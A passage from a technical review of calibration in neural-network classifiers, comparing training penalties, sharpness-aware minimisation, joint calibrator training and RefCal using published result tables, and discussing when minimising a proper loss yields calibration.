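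CLOvE's larger gains are harder to explain. Wald and colleagues applied it by training a new network with three hidden layers on the original network's internal features, using validation data that the original had not been trained on. The new layers and extra data could have raised accuracy even without the calibration penalty, and the paper does not report a control that trains the same layers on the same data with the ordinary loss alone. Wald and colleagues say that their methods probably fail in some cases, and that researchers still need to work out which.

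The same difficulty arises with any method that changes how a network is trained. If Carrell and colleagues are right, anything that reduces overfitting could improve both accuracy and calibration. Applying temperature scaling to an ordinary network and comparing it with the new one shows how much of the better calibration was available without retraining. If the ordinary network is then as well calibrated but still less accurate, good calibration is not enough to produce the extra accuracy.

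That comparison can't rule out that training for calibration helped the network to learn. To test this, researchers would need to train two networks with the same data, learning rates and amount of regularisation, but aim the regularisation at calibration in only one. If generalisation improved equally in both, the regularisation itself would be a likelier cause than its focus on calibration.

### Penalties that hold confidence down

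From about 2016, researchers tried to prevent overconfidence during training with methods that discourage very confident answers.

Label smoothing takes a small share of the target probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and a share of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. In ordinary training, where the target for the true class is 1, a larger gap between its logit and the others always lowers the loss. With label smoothing, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, and rises if the gap grows further.

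A confidence penalty leaves the target at 1 but subtracts a multiple of the entropy of the predicted probabilities from the loss:

loss = −log p(true class) − β × entropy

Entropy is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. For two classes, it is 0.69 at 50% confidence and 0.06 at 99%. If β is 0.5, the loss on a training example is lowest at a confidence of about 90%, so training does not push the confidence above that level.

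Mixup blends pairs of training examples. A picture made of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the target 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The network learns to give intermediate probabilities. It also trains on many new pictures, which is a form of data augmentation and could improve accuracy on its own.

Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already gets right:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

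Here p is the probability of the true class. With γ = 2, the loss is a quarter of the ordinary log loss at p = 0.5 and a hundredth of it at p = 0.9, so raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 on an easy example reduces the loss very little. In 2020, Mukhoti and colleagues promoted focal loss for calibration and interpreted it as log loss with an implicit reward for entropy. This makes it similar to the confidence penalty.

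Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10 using one architecture, a wide ResNet. The results are averages over three runs:

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 95.83% | 2.36% | 1.06% |
| Focal loss | 95.91% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
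| Mixup | 96.34% | 2.21% | 1.33% |
| MMCE penalty | 95.94% | 2.47% | 1.15% |

Focal loss halved ECE without clearly changing accuracy, but almost all of its calibration advantage disappeared after temperature scaling. Mixup raised accuracy by half a point but hardly changed ECE, which varied a lot between runs. If better calibration made these networks more accurate, focal loss should have raised accuracy more than mixup did. The MMCE penalty, which directly penalises miscalibration and is the basis of CLOvE, improved neither accuracy nor ECE by much. It was applied to only one domain here, so this result doesn't test Wald and colleagues' idea. Tan and colleagues also report that, over all their comparisons, focal loss generally lowers accuracy somewhat.

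Results for label smoothing come from Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, who used a share of 0.1 and a 101-layer ResNet:

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: smoothed | ECE: ordinary | ECE: smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.8% | 96.0% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 90.1% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.0% | 65.8% | 26.6% | 4.5% |

On CIFAR-100, label smoothing cut ECE by more than 20 points and raised accuracy by less than one point. On SVHN, it doubled ECE, but accuracy still rose slightly. ECE probably rose because smoothing holds confidence down by a fixed amount, which is too much for a network that is right 96% of the time. With a wide ResNet, smoothing raised accuracy by 4.1 points on CIFAR-100, and on SVHN it again doubled ECE and raised accuracy slightly.

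The SVHN result is close to the test needed to distinguish the two explanations, because restraining confidence worsened calibration without reducing accuracy. But accuracy rose by only a fraction of a point, so the result can't show how label smoothing works when it improves accuracy more. Some researchers also object that these penalties make confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

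### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) was designed in 2021 to improve accuracy on new data. It looks for weights that keep the loss low even if they change slightly, which researchers call a flat region of the loss. Ordinary training may settle in a sharp valley, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. SAM instead tries to minimise the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Each training step has four parts:

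1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Calculate the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them using the second gradient.

Whether flatness itself explains better accuracy is still in dispute, but SAM has often improved accuracy in practice. Tan and colleagues set out to explain why it also improves calibration. Let p be the probability of the true class at the original weights and p̃ the probability after the uphill move. They prove that, under an assumption about the curvature of the loss, p̃ is smaller than p and

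loss after the move ≥ loss before the move − λH(p) + H(p̃)

where H is the entropy of a two-way choice and λ is (1 − p̃)/(1 − p). If p is 0.99 and p̃ is 0.95, λ is 5. Since λ is greater than 1, they argue that SAM puts more weight on raising the entropy at the original weights than on lowering it at the worse point, and so acts like a confidence penalty.

The inequality doesn't quite prove this, because it gives only a lower bound on the loss that SAM minimises. Lowering the loss doesn't guarantee that each term in the bound will move in the desired direction. In the example, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is −0.07, which leaves a gap of 0.12.

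The experimental evidence is better. These are results on ImageNet, where SGD and AdamW are standard training methods and the ViTs are small Vision Transformers:

| Network and training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SGD | 77.0% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, SAM | 77.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| ViT-S/32, AdamW | 65.0% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| ViT-S/32, SAM | 69.2% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
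| ViT-S/16, AdamW | 71.4% | 9.7% | 3.7% |
| ViT-S/16, SAM | 75.4% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

SAM improved accuracy and calibration for every network tested. The gains carried over to blurred and noisy images. On images with impulse noise (random specks), SAM raised the accuracy of ViT-S/16 from 24.3% to 28.9% and cut its ECE from 18.6% to 5.0%.

In the ViT-S/32 results, the ordinary network had an ECE of 2.6% after temperature scaling, slightly better than the SAM network's 3.0% before scaling, but it was still four points less accurate. Good calibration therefore can't account for the SAM network's higher accuracy. SAM was designed to reduce overfitting, and the simplest explanation is that it did so, which improved both accuracy and calibration.

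Tan and colleagues also tested CSAM, a version aimed more directly at calibration. When the probability of the true class is above one half after the uphill move, CSAM multiplies that example's loss by (1 + p̃)^−γ, which reduces the influence of confident examples. On ImageNet, CSAM was 0.5 to 0.8 points more accurate than SAM and had a lower ECE for all three networks. On CIFAR-10, it cut ECE from 0.86% to 0.50%, but accuracy rose only from 96.91% to 96.97%, well within the variation between runs. Of their comparisons, this one comes closest to isolating a calibration term, and it offers some support for the idea that such a term can improve accuracy. However, CSAM also gives difficult examples more relative weight, which could improve accuracy even if calibration had no effect.

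Flatness doesn't always bring better calibration on the training data. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes a training objective called CalMO, tracked calibration while training a small network with two hidden layers. SAM kept the network in flatter regions than ordinary training did, but ECE on the training images rose and fell in much the same way and reached a similar peak. Muon, another training method, brought training ECE almost to zero while test ECE stayed high, so a method that aims only at calibration on the training data may achieve little.

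### Training the network and its calibrator together

Post-hoc recalibration happens after training, so it can't influence what the network learns. Kalampalikis and colleagues try to give calibration that influence with Calibration in One Go (COG), which trains the network and a calibrator, such as a temperature, at the same time. They describe this as a leader-follower game in which the calibrator moves first and the network adapts to it. In practice, both minimise the same log loss on the same training batches, and the calibrator has a lower learning rate so that the network adapts faster.

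Their recommended version has no separate calibrator. It treats the last layer of the network as the calibrator and trains that layer more slowly than the rest. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, the last layer's learning rate was a hundredth of the other layers'. Nothing in the objective refers to calibration beyond what log loss already contains. The table compares this version with ordinary training:

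| Network and dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: COG | Log loss: ordinary | Log loss: ordinary, temperature scaled | Log loss: COG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, SVHN | 95.8% | 95.8% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 89.9% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 65.0% | 70.5% | 2.98 | 1.78 | 1.08 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 67.9% | 2.33 | 1.44 | 1.19 |

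The largest accuracy gain was 5.4 points, for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. Its ECE also fell from 26.6% to 8.0%, compared with 18.9% for the ordinary network after temperature scaling. But the wide ResNet lost accuracy on the same dataset while its log loss improved, and on CIFAR-10 its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.9%. Smaller gains included 1.5 points for a ViT on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 points on a set of 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces. If better calibration generally made networks more accurate, the effect should not change direction so easily with the architecture.

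The learning rates may also explain the large gain. The ordinary ResNet used a rate of 0.0001. With COG, most of the network used 0.001, which Kalampalikis and colleagues chose by testing several values on validation data. The COG runs also divided their learning rates by ten every ten epochs. After 50 epochs, the rates were 100,000 times smaller than at the start, so the network had almost stopped changing long before the planned 300 epochs ended. This works much like early stopping, which limits overfitting and overconfidence whether or not the last layer learns slowly.

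A fair control would be an ordinary network trained with the same tuned learning rate and schedule as COG, but with the last layer learning as fast as the others. Kalampalikis and colleagues compare COG with recalibrated networks, which is a stronger test than most, but they don't include this control. We therefore can't separate the effect of the slow last layer from that of the other training settings.

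COG did not improve accuracy under distribution shift either. For the ResNet, it lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 68.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, from 45.9% to 44.1% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, and from 47.0% to 45.8% on rotated SVHN digits. Log loss improved in all three cases compared with the unadjusted network. On corrupted CIFAR-10, however, applying temperature scaling to the ordinary network left its accuracy at 74.3% and gave a log loss of 1.19, against 1.57 for COG.

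## Whether calibration penalties blur correct and incorrect predictions

Label smoothing and similar penalties stop a network from becoming very confident, which usually lowers its ECE. Critics say the penalties lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike, making the two harder to tell apart. If so, a network could become better calibrated but less useful. For example, a hospital that passes low-confidence cases to a doctor needs the wrong answers to have lower confidence than the right ones.

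Researchers usually measure how well confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions with AUROC, the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. It is 100% if every correct prediction ranks above every incorrect one, and 50% if confidence is unrelated to correctness. Suppose a network makes ten predictions, eight correct with confidence 0.99 and two incorrect with confidence 0.95. Its AUROC is 100%, but its ECE is almost 0.2. If training had given all ten a confidence of 0.8, ECE would be zero and AUROC would be 50%.

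Lowering confidence does not by itself blur correct and incorrect predictions. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would stay at 100% if the confidence of a correct prediction fell from 0.99 to 0.85 and that of an incorrect one fell from 0.95 to 0.70. A penalty makes the two harder to separate only if it changes the order or removes differences in confidence. Label smoothing could do either, because it pulls easy and difficult training examples towards the same confidence.

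### Singh and colleagues' experiments

Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dark Side of Calibration for Modern Neural Networks*, compared ordinary training on log loss with temperature scaling and four training methods. They used three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one on ImageNet. Each cell gives ECE and then AUROC, both as percentages:

| Dataset and network | Log loss | Temperature scaling | Confidence penalty | Label smoothing | Mixup | Focal loss |
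|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 4.80 / 90.9 | 2.99 / 90.7 | 4.29 / 89.2 | 3.93 / 78.3 | 3.75 / 84.4 | 3.48 / 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.69 / 93.8 | 1.35 / 93.7 | 2.37 / 93.6 | 3.82 / 73.5 | 2.67 / 90.1 | 1.73 / 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 2.83 / 92.1 | 2.04 / 91.6 | 2.18 / 91.8 | 2.80 / 73.6 | 3.67 / 89.0 | 1.71 / 91.7 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 16.29 / 85.0 | 6.46 / 84.3 | 13.96 / 84.2 | 8.77 / 82.9 | 7.68 / 83.6 | 9.05 / 83.1 |
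| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 12.17 / 85.7 | 3.49 / 85.1 | 9.80 / 85.4 | 6.21 / 82.0 | 6.02 / 85.8 | 3.98 / 85.9 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 8.47 / 87.2 | 4.68 / 86.4 | 6.10 / 86.8 | 8.22 / 81.4 | 3.55 / 85.8 | 3.06 / 86.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.83 / 86.4 | 2.44 / 86.3 | 2.00 / 86.5 | 5.35 / 85.2 | 1.62 / 86.5 | 8.21 / 85.1 |

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered ECE from 4.80% to 3.93%, but AUROC fell from 90.9% to 78.3%. This means that a randomly chosen incorrect prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen correct one about 22% of the time, up from 9%. The Brier score still improved slightly, from 0.109 to 0.106, so neither ECE nor the Brier score would have revealed that confidence had become worse at separating correct from incorrect predictions.

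Label smoothing had the lowest AUROC in six of the seven rows. In two rows it also raised ECE, so the lower AUROC came with no gain in calibration. Other methods lowered AUROC less. On CIFAR-100, focal loss cut the ResNet's ECE by two thirds and left its AUROC about the same.

Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than label smoothing in every row and never reduced AUROC by more than 0.8 points, even though Singh and colleagues used fixed temperatures of 1.5 for both CIFAR datasets and 1.1 for ImageNet instead of fitting one to each network.

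Label smoothing calibrated the VGG-16 better than temperature scaling did on CIFAR-10.1, a later set of test images collected by the same procedure. It cut ECE from 11.3% to 6.8%, while temperature scaling cut it to 8.2%. But label smoothing again lowered AUROC sharply, from 86.2% to 77.4%, while temperature scaling hardly changed it.

### A flaw in the derivation

Singh and colleagues also derive an equation that links ECE to AUROC. They conclude from it that an engineer can reduce ECE either by lowering confidence or by improving the ranking, and that penalties do only the former. They start by assuming that the network is overconfident in every bin, which gives

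ECE = average confidence − accuracy

This step is correct, but neither term on the right-hand side depends on the ranking. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, half with confidence 0.99 and half with confidence 0.9, and 80 of them are correct. AUROC is 78% if 49 of the correct predictions are in the more confident half, and 50% if they are split evenly between the halves. In both cases, the network is overconfident in each half and its ECE is 0.145.

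To bring in AUROC, Singh and colleagues replace accuracy with a formula from earlier research on decision thresholds. If a is the share of predictions that are right and r is the AUROC, the formula is

accuracy = a(1 − a)(2r − 1) + 1/2

This quantity measures how accurately a confidence threshold sorts the network's predictions into right and wrong, averaged over many thresholds. The network's own accuracy is a.

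The formula can't give an accuracy above 75%, yet the VGG-16 was right on 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images. For the VGG-16's AUROC of 90.9%, the formula gives an accuracy of 55%, which implies an ECE of about 44% instead of the measured 4.8%. The derivation therefore fails to show that a better ranking lowers ECE. The experimental results don't depend on the derivation, because Singh and colleagues measured ECE and AUROC directly.

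### Failure prediction

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found much the same pattern with other networks. Failure prediction means using confidence to detect a model's wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered AUROC by 6 to 9 points for all four networks they tested. For a 110-layer ResNet, it fell from 90.8% to 81.9%. Focal loss cut the same network's ECE from 4.14% to 1.60% and left its AUROC almost unchanged at 90.7%.

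Zhu and colleagues plotted the confidence of correct and incorrect predictions and found that the two distributions overlapped more after label smoothing. They also report that label smoothing and mixup raised ECE on correct predictions alone. The second result is weaker evidence of harm, because accuracy among correct predictions is always 100%, so any confidence below 1 counts as calibration error, even in a perfectly calibrated network.

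How much the damage matters depends on how people use the confidence scores. If a system's threshold is low enough to accept 95% of the correct answers, the ResNet with ordinary training would also have 45.0% of its wrong answers on CIFAR-10 accepted. The figure was 44.8% with label smoothing and 41.2% with mixup, although both methods had lowered AUROC. Their harm must therefore occur at stricter thresholds, so it matters most to a system that acts only on its most confident answers.

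AUROC also doesn't measure how many mistakes a network makes. A better network may make fewer but less obvious mistakes, and so have a lower AUROC. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible share of answers accepted. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, label smoothing raised this average from 1.0% to 2.5%. On CIFAR-100, mixup lowered the average for three of the four networks, even though mixup also reduced AUROC for at least two of those three. For a wide ResNet, the average fell from 5.2% to 5.1%, which is within the variation between runs.

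### Recalibrating a penalised network

If an engineer is going to recalibrate a network anyway, the ECE that matters is the one afterwards. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks before and after temperature scaling. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a smaller convolutional network on news articles (20 Newsgroups). The table gives ECE, averaged over five runs:

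| Dataset | Log loss: before | Log loss: after | Label smoothing: before | Label smoothing: after | Focal loss: before | Focal loss: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% | 0.72% | 1.84% | 1.35% | 1.01% | 0.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% | 0.95% | 2.72% | 2.54% | 3.00% | 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% | 1.35% | 2.27% | 1.37% | 2.34% | 2.14% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82% | 3.11% | 5.85% | 5.22% | 3.82% | 3.77% |

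Ordinary training was the worst calibrated on every dataset before scaling. After scaling, it was the best on every dataset except 20 Newsgroups, where a third method, which penalises large logits, did better. Its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was negligible.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that penalties erase information about which examples are difficult. For each training image, they recorded the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly, assuming that networks learn difficult images later. In ordinary networks, the top logits covered a wide range and partly separated images learned at different times. With label smoothing or the logit penalty, the logits bunched together regardless of difficulty.

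They also tried the opposite of focal loss, multiplying the log loss by (1 + p)^γ to give confident examples more weight. The networks became even more overconfident, but after temperature scaling they had a lower ECE than ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The AUROC results are better evidence of lost information than the ECE results, which don't prove it on their own. With label smoothing, ECE on CIFAR-10 was 2.54% after temperature scaling but 0.94% after histogram binning, so most of the error left after temperature scaling was of a kind that a single temperature can't correct. Binning can bring ECE close to zero even for a network whose confidence is useless for ranking.

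The choice of penalty strength also put the penalised networks at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues chose the strength that gave the lowest ECE on the test data before scaling, but stronger label smoothing tended to give a higher ECE after scaling. For focal loss, the chosen strength also reduced accuracy, from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups.

Tao and colleagues found almost no relation between networks' ECE rankings before and after temperature scaling, on all three of their datasets and for a small group of transformers. A low ECE before scaling is therefore a poor reason to choose a network that an engineer will recalibrate later.

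These networks differed in architecture, not in their penalties, so the result doesn't test Wang and colleagues' explanation. Noise may also account for part of the result, since the rankings from 100 bins and from 500 bins barely agreed after scaling.

### RefCal

RefCal, the two-stage training method in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (May 2026), tries to improve calibration, accuracy and discrimination together. The first stage turns each image into a vector of length 1 and aims to place images of the same class close together. Its refinement loss for an image is

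½ × (distance to the nearest image of the same class)² − ½ × (distance to the nearest image of another class)²

If those distances are 0.2 and 1.0, the loss is 0.02 − 0.5 = −0.48. RefCal minimises this loss indirectly, using an existing method called supervised contrastive loss, which compares each image with many others of the same and different classes. The paper proves that the contrastive loss is always larger than the refinement loss, so a low contrastive loss guarantees an even lower refinement loss. In the second stage, the engineer can use any calibration method to train the final linear layer.

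The experiments cover small images, a version of ImageNet with unequal class sizes, and corrupted images, among others. These are results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and on a long-tailed version, in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. Each cell shows the result without RefCal and then with it:

| Dataset and calibration method | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
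| Long-tailed, none | 47.6% → 58.5% | 94.0% → 96.2% | 21.7% → 13.8% |
| Long-tailed, label smoothing | 47.8% → 58.9% | 92.1% → 96.7% | 9.2% → 8.8% |
| Long-tailed, MMCE | 49.1% → 55.9% | 94.4% → 95.0% | 25.9% → 7.9% |
| Long-tailed, mixup | 52.9% → 56.4% | 95.8% → 96.4% | 6.1% → 18.8% |
| Standard, none | 73.9% → 76.1% | 98.3% → 98.4% | 6.0% → 5.2% |
| Standard, label smoothing | 74.7% → 75.8% | 98.3% → 99.1% | 11.0% → 9.2% |
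| Standard, MMCE | 72.7% → 75.0% | 98.1% → 98.4% | 8.7% → 8.4% |
| Standard, mixup | 78.3% → 74.8% | 98.5% → 98.2% | 5.5% → 27.0% |

All three measures improved in six of the eight rows, with the largest gains in accuracy on the long-tailed data. The exceptions were the two mixup rows, where ECE rose sharply. The paper acknowledges that RefCal can be difficult to combine with mixup and two other methods.

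The AUC column doesn't address Singh and colleagues' objection, because the paper describes its AUC as a measure of how well the network separates the classes, which is different from how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. That difference would explain why the paper reports an AUC of 98% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, while Singh and colleagues reported an AUROC of 86% for the same architecture and dataset.

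Some of the comparisons are also doubtful. Temperature scaling raised the ordinary network's ECE from 6.0% to 8.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 7.3% to 27.0% on TinyImageNet, which a well-fitted temperature should not do. RefCal's first stage lasts 1,000 epochs, and contrastive training was already known to improve accuracy, so calibration may contribute little to the gains.

However, the paper's theoretical point is sound. The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, so if it were fixed, any fall in calibration error would mean an equal rise in refinement error. But training can lower the Brier score, so both errors can fall.

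### How general the trade-off is

Zhu and colleagues agree that better calibration need not mean worse ranking, and their experiments support this. One method they tested, correctness ranking loss, penalises the network when it is more confident about one training image than about another it has classified correctly more often so far. Another combines sharpness-aware minimisation with averaging the network's weights during training. Each method improved both ECE and AUROC for all four networks on both CIFAR datasets. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the combined method cut ECE from 4.14% to 0.50% and raised AUROC from 90.8% to 93.8%.

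The trade-off therefore comes from particular penalties and is not inherent in calibration. Label smoothing is the clearest case, but its effect varies greatly between datasets. In the two groups' experiments, it lowered AUROC by 6 to 20 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 1 to 6 points on CIFAR-100. In Singh and colleagues' single ImageNet comparison, the drop was about 1 point.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the blurring is weaker on ImageNet because their network overfitted less there, with a training accuracy of only 78%. Overfitting can't be the full explanation, because training accuracy was above 99% on both CIFAR datasets and the blurring was still much weaker on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy may matter too. These networks are right about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10, so most test predictions there probably have close to the highest confidence that label smoothing encourages,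 and the few wrong ones are hard to pick out. On harder datasets, more of the wrong predictions may fall well below that level. Neither group tested this explanation.

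## Whether minimising a proper loss makes a network calibrated

Engineers usually train classifiers on log loss, a proper loss, which is minimised by the true probabilities, and these are calibrated. Training on log loss should therefore produce a calibrated network if the model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data to find them. If either condition fails, a model can minimise its loss and still be miscalibrated. A model will also be well calibrated under the weaker condition that no gentle adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss on new data by much. It can meet this condition without being accurate.

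### A limited model can minimise log loss and be miscalibrated

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that logistic regression is not always well calibrated, even though it optimises log loss directly. The paper cites the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, which says that this direct optimisation makes logistic regression well calibrated by default.

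Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the sum t into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). In their counterexample there is one input, x. Half the cases belong to class 0 and have x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1 and have x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The model with the lowest expected log loss is roughly σ(1.45x):

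| x | True probability of class 1 | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.90 |

More data would not help, because the true probabilities follow a step function and logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve. With a weight of zero, logistic regression predicts 0.5 for every case. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its expected log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the fitted curve. Minimising the loss therefore leads away from the calibrated model and raises accuracy from 50% to 75%.

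Decision trees don't have this problem. A tree sorts cases into groups and gives each group a probability, and changing those probabilities produces another tree of the same shape. If a tree were miscalibrated, changing its probabilities could lower its expected loss, so a tree with the lowest expected loss must be calibrated.

### Local optimality and smooth calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower a strictly proper loss. That covers every conceivable relabelling, including ones that send 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1, which a neural network could not easily learn. Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only gentle adjustments. Let f(x) be the predicted probability, y the outcome (0 or 1) and η an adjustment that depends only on the prediction. For squared loss, they define the post-processing gap as

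gap = E[(y − f(x))²] − min over η of E[(y − f(x) − η(f(x)))²]

E is the expected value over new data. The function η must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the adjustments to two predictions can differ by no more than the predictions do. The adjusted predictions must also stay between 0 and 1. A model with a small gap is locally optimal in the paper's sense, even if a completely different model would have a much lower loss.

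Their measure of miscalibration is the smooth calibration error:

s = max over η of E[(y − f(x)) × η(f(x))]

This time η must be 1-Lipschitz with values between −1 and 1. The average is large if η is positive where the predictions are too low and negative where they are too high. For a perfectly calibrated model, the errors cancel at every level of prediction, so s is zero. The central theorem ties the two quantities together:

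s² ≤ gap ≤ 2s

Expanding the square proves the upper bound, because it shows that an adjustment η lowers the loss by 2E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))] − E[η(f(x))²], which is at most 2s. If η attains s, adjusting each prediction by s × η(f(x)) lowers the loss by at least 2s² − s² = s², which gives the lower bound.

The gap can equal the lower limit and come close to the upper one. If a model gives 0.6 to every case and the event happens half the time, s is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01, exactly s². The earlier predictor, which gave 0.49 to cases where the event never happens and 0.51 to cases where it always does, comes close to the upper limit. Its ECE was 0.49, but its smooth calibration error is only 0.0049, because moving both predictions to 0.5 would calibrate it. The best gentle adjustment moves them to 0.48 and 0.52, which lowers the Brier score by 0.0097, almost 2s.

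Log loss needs a different version of this result, because it can become very large when a confident prediction is wrong. Suppose two equally common groups have true rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and a model's predictions for them approach 0 and 1. The smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the possible reduction in log loss from adjusting the predictions grows without limit. Błasiok and colleagues therefore adjust the logits by at most 4, instead of adjusting the probabilities, and prove a similar two-sided relation.

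### Why a large network might be locally optimal

Bending the S-shaped curve in the counterexample would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't bend it. A neural network can make such an adjustment with an extra layer or two. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that if extra layers would noticeably improve a leading network's test loss, its engineers would already have added them.

They also prove a formal version. Suppose an engineer chooses the model that minimises

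expected squared loss + λ × complexity

and that any gentle adjustment raises complexity by at most 1. The chosen model's gap can't exceed λ, since otherwise the adjusted model would have had a lower total. Its smooth calibration error is then at most √λ, or 0.1 if λ is 0.01. Many researchers suspect that ordinary training implicitly favours simple networks in some such way, but nobody has identified the measure of complexity involved.

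The theorem concerns loss on new data, while training lowers the loss on the training set. A network that has memorised a small dataset may have no easy improvements left on its training images but many on test images, which is the calibration gap that Carrell and colleagues measured. If the dataset is so large that the network sees each example about once, the two losses are nearly the same. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains why recent networks are often better calibrated than the image classifiers of 2017. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that its link to real networks is heuristic, and their theorems cover only two-class problems.

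Local optimality does not guarantee accuracy, because it compares a model only with adjusted versions of itself. For example, a model that always predicts the overall rate has a gap of zero, because no adjustment can lower its expected loss. If a model has a smooth calibration error of 0.1, a gentle adjustment can always lower its Brier score by at least 0.01, but may not change any of its answers.

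### Direction and length in a Gaussian model

Finite data can cause miscalibration even when the model can represent the true probabilities. Berta and colleagues study a case that can be solved exactly. Two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. The true probability is then σ(w*·x) for some weights w*, so logistic regression can represent it.

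The learned weights w have a direction and a length. Berta and colleagues measure length relative to the spread of the data, so that it equals the standard deviation of the logit within each class. They summarise the direction by a number a, the model's expertise, which is highest when w points the same way as w*. The error rate is

error = Φ(−a/2)

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. An expertise of 2 gives an error rate of 15.9%. Length doesn't appear in the formula because doubling every weight doubles every logit without changing its sign.

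Confidence, by contrast, depends on length. When the model produces a logit t, the true log-odds are t × a/length, so the model is calibrated exactly when its length equals its expertise. Here are three models with an expertise of 2:

| Length of weights | Predicted probability when the true one is 0.88 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 15.9% |

Dividing the last model's logits by a temperature of 2 makes it perfectly calibrated. In this setting, temperature scaling always removes all calibration error. Real networks' logits need not follow bell curves, so a single temperature may leave some miscalibration.

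### Overconfidence with more examples than parameters

In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that overconfidence can arise without memorisation, although it is commonly attributed to networks having enough parameters to memorise their training data. They generate labels from a logistic model with d independent, normally distributed inputs, then fit ordinary logistic regression without regularisation to n examples, with n much larger than d.

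When n and d are both large and d/n is small, the fitted model is overconfident at every predicted probability above 0.5. This overconfidence is roughly proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves it. By symmetry, predicted probabilities below 0.5 are too low.

The cause is an error in both the length and the direction of the fitted weights ŵ. If θ is the angle between ŵ and the true weights w*, then the true rate among cases with predicted probability p is the average, over a standard normal variable Z, of

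σ( (|w*|/|ŵ|) × cos θ × logit(p) + |w*| × sin θ × Z )

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the true weights have length 1, the fitted ones have length 1.1, and cos θ is 0.95. A prediction of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20, which the formula shrinks to 1.90, or a probability of 0.870. The term with Z stands for information in the inputs that the fitted model misses. Averaging over it lowers the result slightly further, to about 0.866, because the sigmoid flattens as it rises above 0.5. The event therefore happens in about 87% of these cases instead of 90%.

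Bai and colleagues checked the theory with 100 inputs and between 400 and 10,000 simulated examples. The model was overconfident at every sample size, most so with the fewest examples, and the theoretical curves almost coincided with the simulated ones. They also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes. It was overconfident on the real labels, and more so on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model, even though these matched its assumptions.

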